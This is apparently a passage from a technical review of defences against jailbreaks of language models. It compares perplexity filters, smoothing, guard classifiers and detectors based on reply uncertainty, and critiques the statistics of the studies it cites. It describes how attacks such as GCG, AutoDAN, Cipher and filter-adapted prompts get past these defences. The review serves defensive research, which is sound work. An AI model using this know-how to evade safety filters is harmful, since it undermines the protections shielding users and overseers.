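The last three columns of the table show defences that make several altered versions of a prompt and take a majority vote over the results. SmoothLLM swaps random characters in ten copies of the prompt. Self-Denoised Smoothing makes seven copies, hides 30% of the tokens in each, and has the model fill them in. Semantic Smoothing rewrites the prompt seven times while keeping its meaning. All three work because machine-generated attack strings tend to fail when a few characters change. In its developers' tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success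 rate to below 1%.

A role-play prompt means much the same after any of these changes, so the vote should match what the model would have done without the defence. The averages fit that expectation, since none of the three defences changed the mean attack success rate by more than 2.7 percentage points. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved the success rate on Granite, the only large improvement, but raised it by 12 points on Phi-4.

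*Breaking the Assumptions* attributes the 14-point rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM to the defence itself, and suggests that random characters disturb the wording the model had learned to refuse. The rise passes a standard significance test, with a p-value of about 0.03. But Phi-4's 13-point fall under the perplexity filter, which never triggered, would pass the same test more easily, with a p-value of about 0.016, assuming 100 prompts each with and without the filter. Unless the unexplained 803 records account for that fall, changes of this size can appear in this experiment when a defence does nothing. Repeated runs are needed to establish whether SmoothLLM makes Phi-4 less safe.

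### Filters that classify the content

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison of attack success with and without a filter. Without any safeguard, a fluent attack succeeded in 74% of attempts (95% interval 69% to 79%). With a windowed likelihood filter, which is closely related to the windowed perplexity filter, it succeeded in 72% of scored attempts. The grading model declined to score 30 of the 300 attempts, and counting those all as failures or all as successes would put the rate at 65% or 75%. The filter may therefore have had a small effect, but a much smaller one than a guard model, a second language model trained to recognise harmful content, which reduced success to 3%.

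Other filters that classify content also do fairly well. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several, though no perplexity filter, on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Nearly every jailbreak technique tested could be detected by at least one filter. This is a generous standard, because an operator would have to know in advance which filter to use, or run them all and accept all their false alarms. Results varied widely between filters. When a language model wrote readable attacks against Mistral-7B, the share that got past both the prompt check and the reply check was zero for some filters, 9% for Llama Guard and 53% for a filter designed to detect injected instructions.

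Classifying content is harder when the harm is spread over a conversation and each message looks innocent. *Breaking the Assumptions* also tested a monitor that scores a conversation for harmfulness after every turn. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the conversations where a jailbreak succeeded and 15.1% of those where none did, slightly worse than flagging at random.

### Strings adapted to the filter

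Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, studied attackers who were trying to evade a perplexity filter, unlike the people who wrote the prompts in the audit. To avoid arguments about what counts as harmful, they defined an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "purple". They trained three models of about seven billion parameters to avoid the word, then put a perplexity filter in front of each. They set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any natural test question, so that it raised no false alarms on those questions.

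The filter and the trained model together prevented the word every time against ordinary GCG strings, on all three models. That rate fell to 0% on Llama-IT, 6.7% on Vicuna and 24.2% on Llama-2-chat when the prompts were adapted to the filter. Nearly all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any natural question. Kim and colleagues concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have defended against them.

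That conclusion is too strong. Nearly all the attack prompts had lower perplexity than every natural question, so a rule that also flagged unusually low perplexity would have caught most of them. An attacker who knew about that rule could presumably aim for the middle of the range, so the rule might not work for long, but the experiment doesn't show that the two groups overlap.

The result is relevant to the hope that Jain and colleagues expressed in 2023, when their optimizer could not find strings that were both effective and low in perplexity. The attack in the Purple Problem did not need such a string. The string's perplexity stayed as high as before, but the surrounding text lowered the average for the whole prompt, which was all that Kim and colleagues tested. A windowed filter could still have detected the string. Their result therefore shows that a whole-prompt filter is easy to evade,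 but leaves open whether one string can be both effective and low in perplexity. The low-perplexity suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* are better evidence against the 2023 hope.

Windowed filters also have limits. The one that Mura and colleagues built stopped more than half of the otherwise successful readable prompts written by an attacking model, but it let through most of their own low-perplexity prompts, whose success rate on Mistral-7B fell only from 75.5% to 71.1%. Readable text can evidently still contain surprising stretches. Length may be part of the reason, because the prompts from the attacking models were several times as long as the original requests and so contained more windows. The filter would then be sensitive to wordiness, which is common in harmless prompts too.

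### Why strong detectors are hard to build

Researchers working on image classifiers faced a similar problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Making classifiers robust to such changes proved difficult, and many researchers tried to detect altered inputs instead, which seemed easier. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, in one important sense, detection isn't much easier.

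The proof concerns a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. Call the detector robust at distance ε if it labels the original input x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an altered input x̂, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. At least one exists, because the original x is within that distance. Any accepted input x′ that the search finds must also have the right label, because

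$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

and the detector makes no labelling errors within ε of x. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

The search would take impractically long for a neural network, so the theorem allows for a fast detector where no fast robust classifier exists. Tramèr argues that the theorem still matters because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of training data, not computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. An impressive detector would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification that its inventors hadn't noticed.

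Tramèr checked 14 published detectors by working out how robust a classifier each one's claimed accuracy implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than the best ones known. One detector's claimed accuracy was 75% against changes of size 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best real classifier managed 30% at that size. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors completely.

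This applies to jailbreaks only by analogy. The proof requires a measure of distance that satisfies the inequality above, and a correct label that stays the same for every input within ε. Counting changed words satisfies the inequality, but changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and two versions of the same harmful request may share few words. Tramèr points out a similar problem for images, where an attacker may cover one patch of a picture instead of changing every pixel slightly, and the size of the patch doesn't behave like a distance.

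The analogy still seems good. If a detector caught every disguised harmful request and passed every harmless one, combining it with the model would produce a system that refuses correctly. Safety training has not produced such a system, so a claim that a simple average of surprisals can do so deserves the suspicion that Tramèr recommends for image detectors.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. A filter based on perplexity under a small model such as GPT-2 would fail too, because perplexity is quick to compute. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that keep a message hidden until someone has done a set amount of computation. It also requires the filter to run much faster than the model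 it protects. The researchers invented the model in the proof for this purpose and call it contrived. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it gives little indication of how well one might work for the models people use.

Both proofs concern the worst case, where an attacker finds whatever input the detector handles badly. Neither shows that a filter needing little compute can't stop people who paste in an old GCG string without thinking about defences. But nobody had adapted the prompts in *Breaking the Assumptions* to any of the defences either, and the filter missed every one. Copying a readable prompt from a forum takes no more skill than copying a string of gibberish.

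## Token probabilities in the model's reply

A readable jailbreak can have ordinary perplexity and still change how the model responds. Some researchers therefore score the reply instead of the prompt. Their detectors let the model start answering and record the probabilities of the tokens it generates. An attacker can influence these probabilities only through the prompt.

The token probabilities in a reply depend heavily on whether the model refuses, because safety training repeats stock refusals so often that they become almost perfectly predictable. When Rubenbauer and colleagues gave 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, it refused them all. The first ten tokens of its replies had an average surprisal of about 0.01 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99% per token. For harmless requests, where a reply can open in many ways, the average was 0.14 nats, or about 87%.

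A high score may therefore mean only that the model did not give a stock refusal. The score would signal danger only if it were higher for harmful answers than for harmless ones.

### The effect of reply length

Steindl and colleagues first tested this signal in 2024, using three requests that Llama 2 refuses, about building a bomb, spreading fake news and creating a racist website. They compared each with a disguised version in long-winded, formal English full of rare synonyms, which the model usually answered. For each version, they sampled 25 replies of up to 600 tokens from the 7B and 70B chat models and calculated the predictive entropy. They scored the wording of the replies, whereas methods based on repeated sampling compare their meanings.

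For all three requests and both models, the disguised version scored between 2.1 and 3.6 times as high as the plain one. For the bomb request, the score rose from 144.3 to 310.8 on the 7B model and from 90.2 to 246.7 on the 70B model. These gaps are much larger than the variation between samples, which had standard deviations of about 23 to 59.

The paper mentions no correction for length, and the size of the scores shows there was none. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which limits the entropy of a single prediction to about 10.4 nats, so scores in the hundreds must be totals over the whole reply.

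Length alone could explain the result. Steindl and colleagues do not report how long the replies were, but in later tests by Rubenbauer and colleagues, the median refusal from Llama 2 7B was about 210 tokens. If the refusals of the bomb request were that long and the answers to its disguised version used all 600 tokens, the refusals would average 0.69 nats per token and the answers 0.52, making the refusals the more uncertain replies. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different requests and settings, but it shows that the totals can't establish which replies were less certain per token.

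Steindl and colleagues also had the 70B model simplify the disguised prompts before answering them. The score for the bomb request fell to 181.6 on the 7B model and 93.3 on the 70B model, which they took as a sign of lower uncertainty. But the simplified prompts were very similar to the original requests, so the models may have gone back to refusing and written less. The study also didn't test harmless requests in the same convoluted style, which would have shown whether the style itself raises the score.

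Other models have much shorter refusals, so summed scores would mislead even more. Rubenbauer and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's replies had a median length of 27.5 tokens for plain harmful requests and 230 for jailbreaks. If every token had the same surprisal, the total for a typical jailbreak reply would be more than eight times as high. Falcon3 7B showed the opposite pattern, with medians of 71.5 tokens for plain harmful requests and 15 for jailbreaks. Reply length alone would therefore make summed scores rank the two kinds of request differently on the two models.

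### SENTRY

Rubenbauer and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the 2024 study, removed the effect of length in a detector called SENTRY. It works as follows:

1. The model writes the first ten tokens of its reply, always choosing the most likely token.
2. The detector computes the surprisal of each of those tokens.
3. It removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes, using the average of the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings).
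4. It averages the surprisals, giving more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning more.
5. It flags the prompt if this average exceeds the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts.

If g is the similarity between the sentence x with and without token i, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i \, s(x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{1-|g(x, x \setminus x_i)|}{\sum_{j}\left(1-|g(x, x \setminus x_j)|\right)}$$

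The weights add up to one, so length alone does not raise a reply's score. The researchers first used up to 250 tokens per reply, but they shortened the replies to save computation because the averages on Llama 3 8B were nearly the same.

They tested 50 prompts of each kind on eight models. The table shows the average score of the middle half of each group and, in brackets, the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

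| Model | Benign | Plain harmful (answered) | Jailbreak (answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 (0%) | 0.42 (94%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 (0%) | 0.44 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 (6%) | 1.22 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 (0%) | 0.74 (94%) |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 (0%) | 0.09 (0%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 (62%) | 0.59 (100%) |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 (86%) | 0.16 (96%) |
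| DeepSeek R1 distillation (Llama 8B) | 0.12 | 0.16 (94%) | 0.81 (100%) |

On the four Llama chat models, jailbreaks scored about three to eight times as high as benign prompts. Answers to benign prompts contain no refusal either, so a missing refusal can't explain this gap. Refusals also aren't always the most predictable replies. On Llama 3.1 and 3.2, nearly all replies to plain harmful requests were refusals, and these replies scored somewhat higher than harmless answers.

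The disguise itself is a more likely cause of the model's uncertainty. On each model, all 50 jailbreaks used the same disguise and changed only the request inside it, so they are closer to one attack than to 50. For most models, the disguise was a long role-play preamble with bracketed colour names and numbers scattered through it, which also called for a reply in an unusual style. A harmless question in the same disguise might also have made the model unsure how to begin, but the researchers didn't test any.

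The results for the DeepSeek model support this explanation. The 25th and 75th percentiles of its jailbreak scores were both 0.81, so at least half of the replies had practically the same score. These replies probably began with the same ten tokens, whatever the request was.

### SENTRY's accuracy and its labels

Rubenbauer and colleagues compared SENTRY with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model, and with an unweighted version of SENTRY's average surprisal. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight.

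| Model | SENTRY precision | SENTRY recall | SENTRY F1 | Llama Guard F1 | Unweighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
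| DeepSeek R1 distillation | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The comparison with Llama Guard is unfair because Llama Guard, like SENTRY, saw only the first ten tokens of each reply, which contain hardly any content it could recognise as harmful. Its recall on Llama 2 was 2%. The researchers acknowledge that Llama Guard needs much more text, and they present SENTRY's ability to work with so little as an advantage. That is a fair point about speed, but the test can't show which detector is better at recognising harmful answers. Even with only ten tokens, Llama Guard did much better than SENTRY on Vicuna.

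The unweighted average surprisal had the same recall as SENTRY on all four Llama chat models, so surprisal alone provides most of the signal there. The weights mainly reduced false alarms on those models. They mattered more on the DeepSeek model, where the unweighted average detected nothing. A few heavily weighted tokens must have produced the high jailbreak scores on that model.

SENTRY's threshold flags a quarter of the benign prompts used to set it, and it could flag more in practice. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold was 0.21. The researchers then took prompts from a dataset for harmlessness training and scored up to 2,000 that the model had answered. The middle half of the scores averaged 0.24, so the threshold would flag roughly half of these prompts. Some may have been harmful requests, but they were not jailbreaks of the kind SENTRY was built to detect.

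A larger test used 200 prompts of each kind based on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. SENTRY's F1 for successful jailbreaks was between 0.77 and 0.82 on Mistral and the four Llama chat models, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. The signal therefore persists despite the similar wording. But these harmless prompts had no disguise, so this test doesn't separate the effect of harm from the effect of the disguise either.

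The labels are another weakness. Rubenbauer and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first two sentences contained one of seven phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm really sorry". They counted any other reply to a harmful request as a successful attack, even if it was nonsense or would have turned into a refusal after the tenth token. Stock phrases also tend to lower the surprisal score, so the label and the score partly measure the same thing. This can make the detector look more accurate than it is. The researchers warn that the labels are least reliable for Mistral and Vicuna, which lack a standard refusal phrase.

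### Models that break the pattern

On Falcon3, jailbreaks scored 0.09 and benign prompts 0.21. The model refused all 50 jailbreaks, and predictable refusals should produce low scores. The low score is harmless in practice because no attack succeeded, but it shows that even a strange prompt can score low when the model refuses it.

Vicuna's result is more troubling because the model answered 96% of the jailbreaks, yet they scored lower than benign prompts (0.16 against 0.19). Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, since they see the signal as a by-product of such training.

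The other models don't fit that account well. By the keyword labels, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of plain harmful requests, more than Vicuna did, and Mistral answered 62%. Both still had high scores for jailbreaks. Weak safety training therefore doesn't remove the signal, and the off-distribution hypothesis is hard to defend if the relevant distribution is the safety data. The idea that odd prompts make the opening of a reply hard to predict would explain these two models better, but it doesn't explain Vicuna's confidence.

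### Confidence in the first token

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use only the first token of the reply. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt and runs the model as usual. It then divides the logits z for the first token by a number called the temperature, τ, and takes the highest resulting probability as the model's confidence:

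$$\text{confidence} = \max_v \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

The detector flags the prompt if this confidence is below a threshold.

Temperature can change which of two prompts gets the higher confidence. In an example from the paper, one set of logits is 10, 9 and 1, and another is 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.731 and 0.787, so the second prediction is more confident. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.619 and 0.576, and the order reverses. This happens because a higher temperature gives more weight to the less likely tokens, and the second set has two fairly strong alternatives. Chen and colleagues chose the temperature for each model from training data, so their detector required some examples of jailbreaks.

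They tested it on several kinds of jailbreak and, for comparison, on harmless conversations, reasoning problems and language-understanding tasks. The table gives AUROCs for AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces long, readable preambles, and Cipher, which frames the exchange as a coded conversation. All the figures include the temperature adjustment.

| Model | AutoDAN, no instruction | AutoDAN, with instruction | Cipher, no instruction | Cipher, with instruction |
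|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Without the instruction, low confidence detects attacks well on Llama 2 but poorly on Vicuna. Vicuna 13B was almost always more confident when answering an AutoDAN prompt than when answering a harmless one (AUROC 0.05). This agrees with Rubenbauer and colleagues' result for Vicuna, although they used different attacks and scores. A likely reason is that automated attacks often search for prompts that make a particular opening to the reply very probable.

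Reversing the rule for Vicuna, so that it flags high confidence, would give an AUROC of 0.95 against AutoDAN. But the original rule had an AUROC of 0.55 against one group of hand-written jailbreaks on the same model, so the reversed rule would get 0.45 against those, slightly worse than guessing. The direction of the signal therefore depends on both the model and the attack.

The added instruction produced most of the improvement. According to Chen and colleagues, it raises confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak draws the model's attention away from the instruction. They supported this by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the first token on Vicuna 7B. A simpler possibility is that the instruction, a short sentence, has less influence when it comes before a long prompt, and AutoDAN prompts run to hundreds of words. Chen and colleagues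 adjusted their estimate for length but didn't report separate results for long harmless prompts.

The instruction doesn't need to mention safety. On Llama 2 7B, "Respond in a way that promotes safety" gave an AUROC of 0.962 against AutoDAN, and "Let's think step by step" gave 0.961. This suggests that the instruction helps by changing how predictable the reply's opening is, without making the model more sensitive to harm.

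The confidence detector often had a high false positive rate. Against AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B, it caught 93% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 7B it caught 68% and flagged 23%, and on Guanaco 13B it caught 87% and flagged 44%. It did best against Cipher on Llama 2 13B, where it caught 99% and flagged 1%. Prompt perplexity was more consistent against unreadable GCG strings, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on all six models, while the confidence detector's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to nearly 1.00.

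Chen and colleagues also trained the instruction's internal representation so that the model's confidence fell on jailbreaks and rose on harmless prompts. This raised the AUROC against AutoDAN to between 0.97 and nearly 1.00 on the three 7B models. Against Cipher, which was not in the training data, it reached 0.99 on Llama 2 but only 0.88 on Guanaco. These results are weak evidence about natural uncertainty, because the training turns the model's confidence into a jailbreak classifier.

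An attacker with full access to the model and the detector could defeat the untrained version. Optimising attack strings against both Vicuna 7B and the detector lowered the AUROC to 0.48, about the same as guessing. Strings optimised in this way on other models did not evade the detector when transferred to Vicuna, and the AUROCs were about 0.9.

### A classifier trained on early probabilities

If attacks raise confidence on some models and lower it on others, a classifier could learn the direction from examples. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) record the surprisals of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the reply. They feed these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. One group contained replies to jailbreaks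 that Llama Guard classified as successful, and the other, replies to ordinary instructions and factual questions.

On Llama 2 7B, the classifier caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and every AutoDAN attack. It flagged 0.25% of ordinary instructions and none of 2,000 factual questions. On Vicuna 13B, it caught 99% of GCG attacks, 96% of AutoDAN attacks and about 80% of readable attacks written by language models, but also flagged about 12% of harmless prompts.

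OpenAI's interface exposed only the five most likely tokens at each position, so Candogan and colleagues used 25 positions instead for its models. The classifier caught 71% of GCG attacks and 98% of AutoDAN attacks on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4 it caught 9 of 15 GCG attacks (60%) and all 25 AutoDAN attacks, though these samples are small. On GPT-4o mini it caught 96% of GCG attacks and 71% of readable attacks. False positive rates on these models ranged from about 8% to 17%.

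The classifier's failures on unfamiliar attacks are more informative about uncertainty. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG attacks caught 98% of other GCG attacks but no AutoDAN attacks, and a version trained only on AutoDAN caught 98.5% of AutoDAN attacks but no GCG attacks. If both attacks made Vicuna uncertain in a similar way, training on one should have helped at least a little with the other. Instead, each attack seems to leave its own pattern in the opening of the reply.

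Some related attacks did share a pattern. Training on PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, was enough to catch 84% of PAP attacks, which use persuasive language. Candogan and colleagues therefore argue that a defender needs examples of each broad type of attack, not of every attack, and that retraining takes only seconds. That may be manageable, but needing examples of known attacks removes much of the appeal of an uncertainty signal, which was that it might work without them.

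The classifier also flagged harmless requests of a kind missing from its training data. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of coding prompts when its training data contained none. Adding 200 examples reduced this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, it flagged only 0.2% even without those examples, so again the result depends heavily on the model.

The researchers also checked whether the classifier was only recognising replies that open with "Sure, here is", as many attacks demand. They added an instruction to harmless prompts telling the model to use that opening, and 96.5% of the replies began that way. On Vicuna, the false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, so the classifier was not just detecting the phrase. But the instruction removed nearly all the false alarms even though the questions were no more harmless than before.

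Their main tests did not include any plain harmful requests, and neither did Chen and colleagues' experiments, where every harmful prompt was a jailbreak and every harmless prompt was undisguised. So neither study can show whether its detector responds to the harm in a request or only to the way the request is presented.

### The margin between complying and refusing

A model that is certain to refuse and a model that is certain to comply can have the same entropy. Park, Park and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, add the missing direction. They drew up one list of words and phrases associated with complying, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and another associated with refusing, such as "I cannot" and "illegal". At each step t of the reply, they average the ten highest logits from each list and take the difference:

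$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

A positive margin means that the complying words score higher, whichever token the model then outputs. The researchers call the method Temporal Logit Observability because it follows the margin through the whole reply. It requires the logits of the listed words, which are rarely among the most likely tokens. When the researchers kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, as many commercial interfaces do, the margin bore almost no relation to the true one.

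The test covered four models and three kinds of attack, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. All 720 prompts were attacks, so the task was to predict which would succeed. The number of tokens before the refusing words first became the more probable ones gave an AUROC of 0.784. Searching the reply for refusal keywords gave 0.748, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Even this small advantage may come from pooling all the prompts. A score can get a higher pooled AUROC by ranking attacks on an easily attacked model above attacks on a resistant one, even if it cannot separate successes from failures on either model. The AUROC averaged over the 12 combinations was 0.679 for the crossing time and 0.702 for the keywords. For GCG attacks on Qwen, the crossing time was close to guessing, at 0.519. Entropy didn't help there either, since successful attacks on Qwen had almost the same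 entropy as the full set of harmful prompts.

Park and colleagues then used the margin to stop replies early. If the refusing words never moved ahead during the first five tokens, their rule replaced the reply with a standard refusal. This cut the average attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. All the reduction came from GCG and DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction. The rule stopped none of the 41 successful attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

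They report no false alarms on plain benign questions. This is odd, because the rule passes a harmless answer only if the refusal words move ahead within five tokens. Unless the check used a different rule, that must have happened in every reply to these questions, although the model presumably wasn't refusing. The refusal list includes common words such as "rules" and "terms", so the margin may often turn negative in ordinary text.

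### Disguise, refusal or danger

Park and colleagues also tested their rule on harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks, which the other studies did not do. The rule stopped 46% of these requests and about 67% of the successful attacks, so most of its effect seems to come from the format. Adding a condition on the margin before the reply begins reduced false alarms on the harmless requests to 12.6%, so the logits may contain some information about the request itself.

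SENTRY's smaller test allows a rough estimate of how well it detects harmful answers to undisguised requests, because the cases to catch appear to have included plain harmful requests that the model answered. The DeepSeek model answered 47 of these requests and all 50 jailbreaks, and SENTRY's recall of 0.68 means that it caught about 66 of the 97. If it caught all the jailbreaks, which is likely given their scores, it caught only about 16 of the 47 plain requests, or 34%. The same calculation for Mistral gives about 12 of 31, or 39%. Since the threshold flags 25% of benign prompts by design, SENTRY was only slightly better than chance at detecting harmful answers to plain requests.

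These scores therefore seem to measure mainly how predictable the opening of a reply is. Stock refusals have very predictable openings, and ordinary answers usually have fairly predictable ones, whether or not their content is harmful. Replies to unusually disguised prompts can have much less predictable openings. The scores can still be useful on a model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests, because its remaining harmful answers are mostly replies to disguised prompts. If a model answers plain harmful requests, a filter based on these scores would miss most of its harmful answers.

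## Disagreement between repeated answers

An unusual opening can raise the surprisal of a single reply even when the model would always respond the same way. Sampling several replies to the same request and comparing their meanings avoids this problem. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure that does this. As a safety signal, it relies on the conflict hypothesis, which predicts a mixture of refusals and answers.

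### Ten answers to one request

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe ten answers as a typical sample. The counting version of semantic entropy treats each group's share of the answers as its probability. If five answers refuse and the other five give the same harmful information, each group has a share of one half, and the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Other mixtures give these values:

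| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ten refusals | 0 |
| Ten harmful answers with the same meaning | 0 |
| Nine refusals and one harmful answer | 0.33 |
| Five refusals and five harmful answers with the same meaning | 0.69 |
| Five refusals and five harmful answers with different meanings | 1.50 |
| Ten harmless stories with different plots | 2.30 |

The measure can detect when a model sometimes answers a request and sometimes refuses, but it misses a harmful answer or a lie that the model repeats every time. A harmless request for a story gets the highest score in the table. A detector could avoid that false alarm by sorting responses into only two groups, refusals and answers. The stories would then score zero, but so would any set of ten harmful answers, however much they differed.

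Small samples also cause missed cases. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, ten samples will all be refusals about 60% of the time, and the entropy estimate will then be zero. McCabe and colleagues found that estimating semantic entropy from the counts in ten answers gives too low a value on average. They correct for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. Part of the method is the Good–Turing estimate, which raises the number of meanings found in n answers from k to kn/(n − f), where f is the number of meanings that appear only once. For example, if ten answers contain four meanings and two of those appear once, the estimate is five meanings. But if all ten answers share one meaning, the estimate stays at one.

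### How often answers disagree

Models respond inconsistently to a fair number of plain harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 such requests 20 times each on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, 13% to 24% received more than one label across the five seeds.

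Some of these changes were only between refusing and giving partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also added noise. On one model, it gave different labels to identical replies for 9 of 154 requests.

Across the four models, 454 combinations of a model and a request had at least one fully compliant reply. About 400 of these had both compliant and non-compliant replies, which corresponds to the 11.4% figure. In the other 55 or so, about 12% of the 454, the model complied all 20 times, so a detector that looked for disagreement would miss them.

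This result is fairly encouraging for plain requests to small models that usually refuse. It probably doesn't extend to jailbreaks, because the people who write them select prompts that work reliably. In Rubenbauer and colleagues' tests, four of the eight models answered every jailbreak.

Disagreement also seems to reflect unclear rules more than danger. Larsen classified the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Using disagreement as a warning sign would therefore tend to flag requests for a passage from a novel more often than requests for help with self-harm.

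Models can also treat harmless requests inconsistently when the wording changes. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) paraphrased 2,000 requests from collections of harmless prompts that look risky to make a set of roughly 10,000 prompts. At a temperature of zero, Llama 2 13B refused 62% of them and Llama 2 7B refused 59%. The other seven models refused between 2% and 8%.

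To measure contradictions, Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Their "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts whose comparison score exceeds a threshold. Half of that score comes from differences in perplexity and most of the rest from differences between token representations, so the rate is not the share of requests whose paraphrases got mixed decisions. It was 41% for Mistral 7B and 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B, although both models refused about 4.7% of prompts. Qwen's low rate could mean that its refused and accepted prompts had similar perplexity, not that it treated paraphrases alike.

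The paraphrases may also differ in meaning, because the filter accepted a similarity of 0.60 between sentence representations. Neither Larsen nor Anonto and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether disagreement is more common when a request is dangerous.

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five separate guard classifiers on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts and found that they also reject harmless paraphrases at their default thresholds. Punjabi proposes comparing a prompt's score with the scores of harmless paraphrases. A harmless prompt's score should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, which makes it possible to control the false positive rate. This works only if real users' wording resembles the paraphrases.

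### When every answer has the same meaning

Training can remove disagreement even when a model is wrong. In *The Alignment Tax* (March 2026), Liu sampled ten answers from a Qwen3 model to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one meaning group for 40% of questions when grouped by shared word pairs, and for 79% when grouped by the similarity of their vector representations. The second figure depends heavily on the similarity cutoff, falling to 60% with a slightly stricter cutoff and rising to 92% with a slightly looser one.

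Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more varied, helped only partly. In a smaller test with 50 questions and five answers each, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

On the questions with only one group, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 for detecting wrong answers, because it is zero by definition for all of these questions and so can't rank them. Token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603, which is better than guessing but weak. On all 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.599 and the two versions of semantic entropy scored 0.542 and 0.548.

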